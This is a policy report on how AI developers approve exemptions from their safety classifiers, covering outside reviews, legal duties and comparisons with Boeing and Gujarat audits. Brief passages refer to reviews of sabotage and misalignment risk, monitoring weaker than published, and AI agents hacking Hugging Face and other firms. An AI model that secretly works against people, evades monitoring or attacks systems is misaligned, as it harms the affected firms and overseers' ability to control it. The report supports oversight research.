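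Anthropic also promises to commission a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether the officer examines major contracts, but would not assess whether the exemptions in them were sound, because Anthropic limits the review to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes".

### What outsiders have examined

METR has done most of the published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but none of them has covered exemptions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would secretly work against people's interests. METR then reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. It reviewed two sections of the August report, publishing its review of the one on misalignment (models acting against their developers'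 intentions) on 20 October and its review of the one on automated research on 5 November.

The February review shows that an outside reviewer can obtain information a company has not published. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) found the section's argument inadequate and, at the time, expected Anthropic to revise the public text along lines the two had discussed. If a reviewer had asked as many questions about exemptions, Anthropic would probably have had to say who approves them.

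SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Anthropic's filters but not how Anthropic chooses exempt customers. It also wasn't fully independent, because Anthropic had consulted it in 2025 about how someone might use a model to make a weapon, and the safeguards it later judged were built on an analysis it had helped to shape. Expertise in this field is scarce, and this overlap is a much smaller problem than a financial stake would be.

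There is no public sign that anyone outside Anthropic or OpenAI has reviewed a set of exemption approvals to see whether they were justified. The US government helps decide on applicants for the top tier of Anthropic's cyber programme, so it is a poor choice to review those approvals later.

Such a review could be small. If one in twenty of Anthropic's approvals were unsound, a reviewer who read 60 files chosen at random would have less than a 5% chance of missing all the unsound ones. The reviewer could publish the number of failures and the reasons for them without naming a customer or revealing the vetting criteria. The largest exemptions would need separate review, because a random sample could easily miss the contract for 10,000 people.

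### How independent METR is

Anthropic selects its external reviewers, but in the formal process the Trust must approve its choice. Under the policy, the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. METR relies on donations and has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

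The policy permits friendships, and METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also discloses that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes these disclosures and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it faced the independence rules that apply to accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

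METR's conclusions are some evidence against the first charge, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call Anthropic's February argument inadequate, or to suggest in November that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold the company thought they hadn't. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't block a deployment or withdraw an exemption.

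METR's access and its freedom to publish have varied. For the misalignment review, it saw only Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and Jurkovic and colleagues call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, the veto gave METR less freedom than Anthropic's policy promises reviewers in a formal external review.

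Even with that limited access, METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and they made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The public account of exemptions also relies on monitoring and has large redactions, so outsiders can't assume that the missing parts would be reassuring.

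Anthropic's arrangement with METR became much closer on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Under Dario Amodei's September proposal for embedded evaluators, their job would include verifying that a company follows its safety practices and commitments. That description covers exemptions, and METR's team may now be able to look at the approval records, but it has not said that it has done so.

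Sharing an office makes it easier to ask questions but harder to stay detached. The redaction rules also still favour Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping competitors. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and describe in general terms what it had to leave out, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

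A review of exemptions would probably face similar redactions, since the files contain customers' names and research plans. That is a reason to agree in advance on a few figures that the reviewer may always publish, such as the share of applications Anthropic refused and the share of sampled approvals the reviewer thought were wrong.

### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic also asked an instance of its own Claude model, Mythos 5, to check part of the August report. It gave the model access to internal documents, Slack channels and the company's codebase, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes and began its review by acknowledging its conflict of interest as "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models".

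The model's review described the section as candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. It said that one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported, that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had redacted a whole incident, among the most informative about alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it did not delay the report to do so.

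This was an internal check, since Anthropic trained the model that did the review, chose the question, controlled the access and decided what to publish. It was still useful, because the model had access to far more internal material than METR had for its October review, and its review revealed that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the misalignment rating, which outsiders would otherwise not have known.

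The review appears in the Anthropic report's chapter on misalignment, so it didn't cover the biology safeguards or exemptions. A similar search by a model could easily find mistakes by comparing Anthropic's approval records with the list of accounts that run without filters and flagging any mismatch for a person to investigate. But because Anthropic trains and instructs the model, the results couldn't settle whether the company was right to approve a valuable customer.

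### OpenAI's chain of command

Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks, the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reviews evidence on a model's dangerous abilities and on the safeguards meant to contain them, then makes recommendations. The leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group's involvement. Later revisions may have changed the details.

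Under the framework, limiting access to trusted users is one kind of safeguard. The group therefore probably reviews the criteria for a programme such as Daybreak when OpenAI relies on them to justify releasing a model. It may never see how staff apply those criteria to a particular bank or laboratory. The leadership picks the group's members and can reject its advice, so the group can improve a decision more easily than it can stop one.

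The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the leadership's decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse those decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could require extra safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under terms agreed in 2025, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. This gives the committee some distance from management. But the Foundation has a financial interest in the company, since it held about a quarter of the shares after the restructuring.

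Halting a release is also a blunt response to one bad exemption. The committee could presumably order OpenAI to tighten a whole tier of access instead, but only if it knew about the problem. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations, but, as at Anthropic, an unwise approval that followed the rules might not count as a violation.

Employees' willingness to use such channels depends on whether they expect managers to listen. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

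Robinson's criticism is worth taking seriously because the person who writes a company's safety reports is well placed to see how it handles unwelcome findings. But Robinson was criticizing the culture in general, and that isn't evidence that OpenAI approved any customer improperly. OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra's cyber abilities to a small group at first gives its reply some support. A published count of how often the leadership has gone against the Safety Advisory Group's advice would be more informative than either statement.

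## What the law requires of exemption decisions

The European Union, California and New York have each passed rules for developers of the most capable AI models. None requires a developer to name the person who approves an exemption or to get outside permission for one. The EU's rules require some developers to tell a regulator how safeguards differ between versions of a model. They probably also require those developers to record why they made large exceptions.

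Suppose a developer turns off its biology classifier for 5,000 employees of a drug company. The developer sells its model in all three places, earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU's code of practice. Must the developer name the approver, record the reasons, tell a regulator or have someone review the decision?

### The EU Act and its voluntary code

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models, whose harms could spread across the EU) to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't mention exemptions or who approves them. But it covers risks from a model's use as well as its release, so the developer must still assess and reduce any risk that the 5,000 users with unfiltered access create.

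The detail is in the safety chapter of a voluntary code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company can show that it complies with the Act by using the code or by other adequate means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories. It lists Elon Musk's xAI as having signed only the safety chapter, and it does not list Meta.

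Signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The code presumes that they have done so if they fill four roles:

- A board committee or similar independent body oversees how the company handles risk.
- Executives who run core business such as research or product development manage the risk itself.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors that work and must not also run the business activities that create the risk.
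- An internal auditor or equivalent assures the board that the process is adequate.

An approver could therefore report to the head of product without breaking the code, and the main protection would come from the monitoring executive. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer seems the natural choice. But if Jared Kaplan is still the officer and also runs research, Anthropic would need a different monitor to benefit from the presumption, though it could meet the requirement another way.

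The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff incentives and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking. Paying approvers a commission would be hard to reconcile with that, but these signs are only examples, and the code doesn't ban commissions.

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate a new model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. These evaluators can't depend on the company financially or let it control their conclusions. They test the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, but they don't review which customers the company chooses for that version. For some of this outside testing, signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, but they don't have to publish criteria for choosing exempt customers.

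### What an EU signatory would owe

The developer in the example wouldn't have to name the approver, because the code requires it to assign roles but doesn't require it to identify who made each decision.

A signatory that grants an exemption would probably have to record its reasons. Signatories must keep track of "key decisions" in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and show them to the Commission's AI Office on request. Switching off the main biological safeguard for 5,000 people looks like a key decision, though doing so for a laboratory with six staff might not be.

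The clearest duty is to tell the AI Office that an unfiltered version exists. Signatories to the code must give the office a Model Report by the time they release a model, or an interim one if the office allows a short delay. The report must describe each version on the market and how its safeguards differ. Under the code's glossary, a model with different safeguards is a different version. The office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, so it may already know more about exemptions than the public does.

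It is less clear whether the developer must report this particular customer. Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish a new risk assessment and the update before making the change available. The developer could reply that its original report already covered vetted customers, and the code lists limiting access to vetted users as a possible safeguard. That would be a good answer if the report had assumed thousands of exempt users rather than a few hundred.

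If the drug company worked only in the United States, a developer might also argue that it never put the unfiltered version on the EU market. This argument seems weak for biological risks, because an epidemic that started there could reach Europe.

The duty to update also applies when a company discovers that a safeguard was weaker than it had reported. Anthropic's contractor platforms look like such a case. But EU law protects these reports as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic sent an update.

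Nobody outside the developer would have to review the decision. The developer's internal auditors would check whether the risk process was adequate, but they might never open the drug company's file.

### California enforces a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes, among other things, their safeguards, use of outside assessors and internal governance (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

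The developer largely decides what to promise in its framework, but the law then requires it to keep those promises. If the framework required two senior people to sign any exemption for more than 1,000 users, approval by only one would be illegal, but the same approval would be legal if the framework didn't mention exemptions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), sample text for developers to adapt, includes identity checks for customers who want advanced cyberattack capabilities. A developer that adopted that wording would be legally required to carry out those checks.

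Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 but describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The officer's duty to check major contracts comes from the voluntary policy, so California could probably enforce that duty only if the compliance framework also included it.

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement, in any document, about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A developer that exempted 5,000 people from a classifier would risk violating this ban if it claimed that the classifier protected every user. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That may protect a company that didn't know about a gap in its safeguards, as long as its failure to check was also reasonable.

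The developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. Lifting a separate classifier leaves the model unchanged, so it is arguable at best that this duty applies. The developer also defines what counts as a substantial modification in its own framework. The report covers only "generally applicable" restrictions on use, so it could omit an exception for one customer.

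SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report a reckless approval in itself. Its definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm, such as deaths from a weapon that the model helped to make, except when a model deceives its developer. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

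SB 53 would also not have covered much of the problem with Anthropic's contractors. Under the law, giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, and the contractors were helping to train Anthropic's models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Anthropic had overlooked the platforms in its February assessment.

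### Protection for an employee who objects

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably covers a reviewer who vets biology customers but not an account manager. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

The reviewer could report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company broke SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The second ground doesn't require a broken rule, so it could cover a reckless approval that followed every procedure. But the bar is high, because a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single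 incident. A reviewer who thought the drug company's security was mediocre might not meet that bar.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who reports a concern, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. They don't have to share a report with a director or officer accused in it. A complaint about an executive's approval could therefore reach the board without that executive seeing it, though the law doesn't forbid the company from showing it to the executive.

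### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

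The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law in ways that could affect exemptions. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risk, so a two-sentence account of vetting, like the public one in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, might meet California's requirements but not New York's. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The amended act has no whistleblower section.

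Large developers will also need a current disclosure statement on file before they can operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contacts, and the state doesn't judge whether the model or its exemptions are safe.

The most useful provision may be the new regulator's power to make rules. The regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, can consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Without a new law, it could perhaps require developers to report how many people they exempt and which role approves the exemptions.

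| Duty in the example | EU Act with the code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the approver | No | No | No |
| Record the reasons | Probably | Only if its framework promises this | Only if its framework promises this |
| Tell a regulator | Yes, that the version exists; arguable for this customer | Not unless serious harm follows | Not unless serious harm follows, though new rules could require it |
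| Get an outside review of the decision | No | Only if its framework promises this | Only if its framework promises this |

The two state laws also exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, so they would require even less of the developer if the 5,000 users worked for a US agency.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. It prefers to begin with technical discussions, which it has held with developers since 2025, and can follow up with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic announced an annualised turnover of $47 billion in May, on which the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion.

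The European Commission could also find out who approves exemptions. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it demand any information it needs to judge whether a developer complies, and the developer risks a fine for a misleading answer. The Commission could request the drug company's file and the approver's name. If that isn't enough, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also ask for new safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious concern.

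The first test of these powers concerns a different problem, AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the case in October. By 6 December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such lab tests beyond its reach. If they are right, a developer might make the same argument about contractors who work with unreleased models, but could hardly make it about a paying drug company.

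State penalties are much smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and New York's will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an exemption were worth $1 million to a developer and California punished one violation in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, so bad publicity might deter the developer more.

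California has also acted over the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit is about OpenAI's own testing, but a state could make a similar claim against a developer that advertised its safeguards and understated how many people were exempt from them.

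No enforcement action made public by early December 2026 appears to challenge the approval of a customer. The June 2026 US order controlled who could use two Anthropic models, but it was based on export law.

### Proposals for licences and outside approval

The best-known US licensing proposals would require developers, but not each of their customers, to get permission in advance. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body with power to audit companies and strong conflict-of-interest rules for its own staff. Such a body could require a sound exemption process as a condition of the licence and inspect the records.

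A closer precedent comes from biology, where US laboratories must register with the government before they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The FBI screens the people who will have access, and each laboratory names a responsible official. A similar system for AI could register the drug company and screen its users. Screening all 5,000 would be excessive if most of them only wanted the classifier to stop interrupting routine work, so it would make sense to start with those who need the most dangerous capabilities.

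The most practical objection to requiring approval is delay. A vaccine team may lose weeks in an outbreak, and a developer in a country without the rule could win the customer. The seriousness of this problem depends on how many exemptions need approval. Based on Anthropic's February figures, a rule for exemptions above 1,000 users would have applied to only one private contract, which covered up to 10,000 people. The rule could also give the regulator a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to object before an exemption took effect. Companies might split large exemptions to stay under the limit, so the rule would have to count all users at one customer together.

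State capture is harder to solve. A government that approves access could favour its own agencies or punish a developer that had refused it something, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical concern. An independent regulator with published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would reduce the danger, but it would still depend on politicians for its budget and appointments. Large AI companies could also capture the regulator, since they employ many of the people who understand the subject and can afford licensing costs that would hurt a smaller rival.

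The third objection is that an application might reveal secrets, such as which disease a drug company is working on or where its security is weak, and that a regulator holding many such files would attract spies. But companies already trust medicines regulators with unpublished trial data, and an approver of AI access could often manage with less. It would need to know who the users are, which safeguards the developer will lift and how both companies will monitor use, but usually not the structure of an unreleased drug. Some pathogen research is itself dangerous, and the approver could not judge the risk without seeing the plans.

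Anthropic has proposed a lighter federal law that would require developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and ban lying about compliance. Developers would still decide on exemptions themselves. That suits Anthropic commercially, and it would avoid most of the delay and the risk to customers' secrets. But if a developer described its process honestly and applied it badly, the law would give the public little protection until something went wrong.

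## Evidence on conflicted approvers from aviation and pollution audits

None of the laws in force takes exemption decisions away from the developers that profit from them. Developers publish almost nothing about individual approvals, and there seems to be no study of how revenue affects them, so it is hard to tell from AI alone how much this conflict of interest matters. Two cases from other industries are much better documented. In the United States, the aviation regulator let Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who chose and paid pollution auditors and measured the effect.

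### How Boeing employees came to approve Boeing's designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it in the United States. For more than 50 years it has relied on industry staff for part of this work, because manufacturers know their products well and the agency has few engineers. The FAA used to appoint the individual engineers who acted for it, and each one dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that authorised whole companies. An experienced manufacturer such as Boeing could then choose and manage its own approvers, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

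Some Boeing employees decided on the FAA's behalf whether a part or system met the agency's rules, while Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA meant to delegate approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and review dangerous or novel ones itself. By 2019 about 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the agency had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included safety documents on MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total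 of 346 people.

### What the inquiries found about pressure on them

Some of the most direct evidence of pressure comes from a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the approvers who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who feel pressure may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares could be lower. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

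Boeing's approvers also knew things that the FAA did not. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with MCAS, one of them asked what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that repeated activation broke no real requirement and made minor adjustments, and nobody told the FAA about the concern. Repeated activation was later a central factor in both crashes. Several approvers also knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The approvers did not report the result, and no rule required them to.

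This doesn't prove that commercial pressure kept them silent, since an engineer who reads the rules narrowly might have done the same at a company with nothing to gain. But the newer system made silence easier, because Boeing managers and advisers stood between the approvers and the FAA's specialists. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that approvers under the older one knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

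The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in February 2021 that Boeing's process and structure did not ensure that the approvers were independent enough. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. A reviewer who checked only whether they had followed procedure, as in the yearly review Anthropic promises, would probably have found little wrong.

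Some of the pressure would have remained even if a public body had made the decision. The committee found that FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour on at least two safety questions, one about rudder cables on the 737 MAX and one about lightning protection on the 787.

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the House report, sometimes in harsh language, but the inspector general and an international group of aviation authorities found many of the same weaknesses. A bigger limitation is that investigators studied Boeing because two of its aircraft had crashed. The committee did not examine other manufacturers with the same powers, so its findings can't show how often a conflict of interest leads to a bad approval.

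### What the 2020 law changed

Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. An earlier law told the agency to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual, with some exceptions. Congress deleted that instruction in December 2020, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile.

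Congress kept delegation but limited it in the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which also added rules on disclosing safety-critical information. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that the FAA must appoint safety advisers to communicate with approvers throughout certification, and that it can fine supervisors who interfere with approvers or unduly pressure them. The law also ordered an independent review of Boeing's delegated powers. Manufacturers must set up a confidential reporting system for employees, according to the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Section-by-Section Summary* from Senator Cantwell's office. The US Code, as published by govinfo, now requires the head of the FAA to "continuously seek to eliminate or minimize interference" with approvers.

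Reviewers at AI developers have no real equivalent of the advisers or the fines. California protects some whistleblowers, but an account manager who keeps pressing for a doubtful approval probably breaks no law.

There is little evidence on how well the reform has worked. HSToday reported that, after the reform passed, Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the FAA's allegations included undue pressure on approvers. The Senate Commerce Committee later reported that the FAA was investigating continued pressure of this kind. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, and the two that the inspector general's website lists as open do not concern the approvers' independence. But completing a recommendation does not necessarily make engineers feel freer to refuse an approval.

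The size of the fines may also matter. Boeing paid $12 million in 2015 to settle earlier cases, about 0.015% of its gross profit over the five years in which most of the violations occurred. The 2020 law allows larger penalties.

### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Under the usual system, the factory chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the factory's air and water pollution. An audit firm could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for an inaccurate report.

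Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost roughly 40,000. Given this gap, many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

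- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
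- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the usual system. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of those plants without warning their auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% were. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

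The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't chosen or paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. If AI reviewers respond to incentives similarly, a developer can't solve the problem just by hiring conscientious people.

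Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of the average effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

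The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over. More honest audits gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because the regulator was likely to punish them. An honest review of AI exemptions would similarly achieve little if nobody with the power to withdraw an exemption acted on it.

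### Why no single part of the reform gets the credit

Every plant in the treatment group got all the reforms, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably fail alone. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. And without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe.

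There is weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect. The pollution levels they reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that changed then might explain the jump.

A developer that adopted only one part of the Gujarat reforms, such as rotating its reviewers, couldn't cite Gujarat as evidence that this would work. The usual system there already limited how long an audit firm could stay with a plant, and false reporting was still widespread.

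The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing back-checks might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300.

### What carries over to AI exemptions

| | Boeing's approvers | Gujarat's usual audits | AI exemptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays the approver or auditor? | Boeing, which needs the approval | The factory | The developer, which earns money from exempt customers |
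| What does an unfavourable decision cost? | Delay to a valuable aircraft | Probably the client | Revenue, and perhaps the customer |
| When does harm appear? | Rarely, and perhaps years later | All the time, but spread across the public | Rarely, and perhaps years later |
| Can someone check the decision? | Partly, by retesting the design | Yes, by measuring again | Partly, by rereading the file |

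In all three cases, companies that benefit from approval pay for the review, though in different ways. Like a Boeing approver, an AI reviewer works for a company that gains from approval. A Gujarat factory could choose its auditor. An AI customer can't choose its reviewer within a company, but it can choose between companies. If Anthropic refuses a drug company, the drug company can apply to OpenAI. A developer known for easy approvals could win business that way, though there is no public evidence that any developer has tried.

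Refusals are also costly and visible in aviation, pollution auditing and AI. The harm from a bad AI approval is rare and delayed, so it resembles a plane crash more than factory pollution. The first 737 MAX crash came almost 20 months after the FAA certified the aircraft. During that time, anyone judging Boeing's approvals by accidents could have thought they were sound.

The most important feature of pollution audits that doesn't carry over to AI exemptions is remeasurement. A technician can return to a factory, take another sample, and see whether it exceeds the legal limit. Nobody can measure the chance that an approved scientist will misuse a model next year, and most bad approvals will never lead to misuse.

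Counting incidents is a poor way to judge reviewers. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 50 customers who each have a 0.1% chance of misusing the model, and a careless one approves 50 who each have a 1% chance. The careful reviewer has about a 95% chance of seeing no misuse, but the careless one still has about a 61% chance despite taking ten times the risk, so a bonus for avoiding incidents would mostly reward luck.

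An independent reviewer could still check some parts of an approval, such as whether a laboratory exists, whether its staff need the access and whether it protects its access keys as promised. The reviewer could also reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the original decision or the customer's spending. It would be a warning sign if the original decisions were often more favourable to large customers than the reviewer's, although a disagreement alone wouldn't show who was right.

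Planted applications come closer to a pollution reading because the right decision is known in advance. An outside team could submit convincing fakes that reviewers should reject, mixed with applications from unusual but genuine applicants they should accept. A developer could then pay reviewers for accuracy without rewarding those who refuse everyone. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for a similar contract, in which an employer secretly changes the facts and checks whether the agent reports the change. Fake applications would test how well reviewers detect impostors, but wouldn't show whether a genuine employee will later become dishonest.

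### The case for approvers inside the company

In-house approvers know the system best. Aviation authorities around the world delegate approvals to manufacturers partly to use this knowledge, and AI developers' staff have a similar advantage. They can see which requests a classifier blocked, try them on the unrestricted model and judge whether a narrower exemption would be enough. An outsider would need access to confidential models and customer records to do the same.

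Boeing's experience partly supports this argument. More than two years before the second crash, its own approver spotted the danger of repeated MCAS activation, which an overstretched FAA office might never have noticed. But the knowledge stayed inside the company. Requiring approvers to report serious doubts to someone outside would keep the benefit of their expertise, provided that managers couldn't filter the reports.

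Back-checks are also faster. A public agency with a few dozen staff could easily become a bottleneck, and it might respond by handing more work to developers, as the FAA did with Boeing when it ran short of engineers. Back-checks avoid most of the delay because they can take place after an exemption is approved. However, unions representing FAA staff objected in 2017 to relying on later audits of aircraft, arguing that such audits were unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had an interest in keeping their members' jobs, but their concern was reasonable. A developer can switch off an exemption much faster than an airline can refit a fleet, but by then the model may already have helped someone make a weapon.

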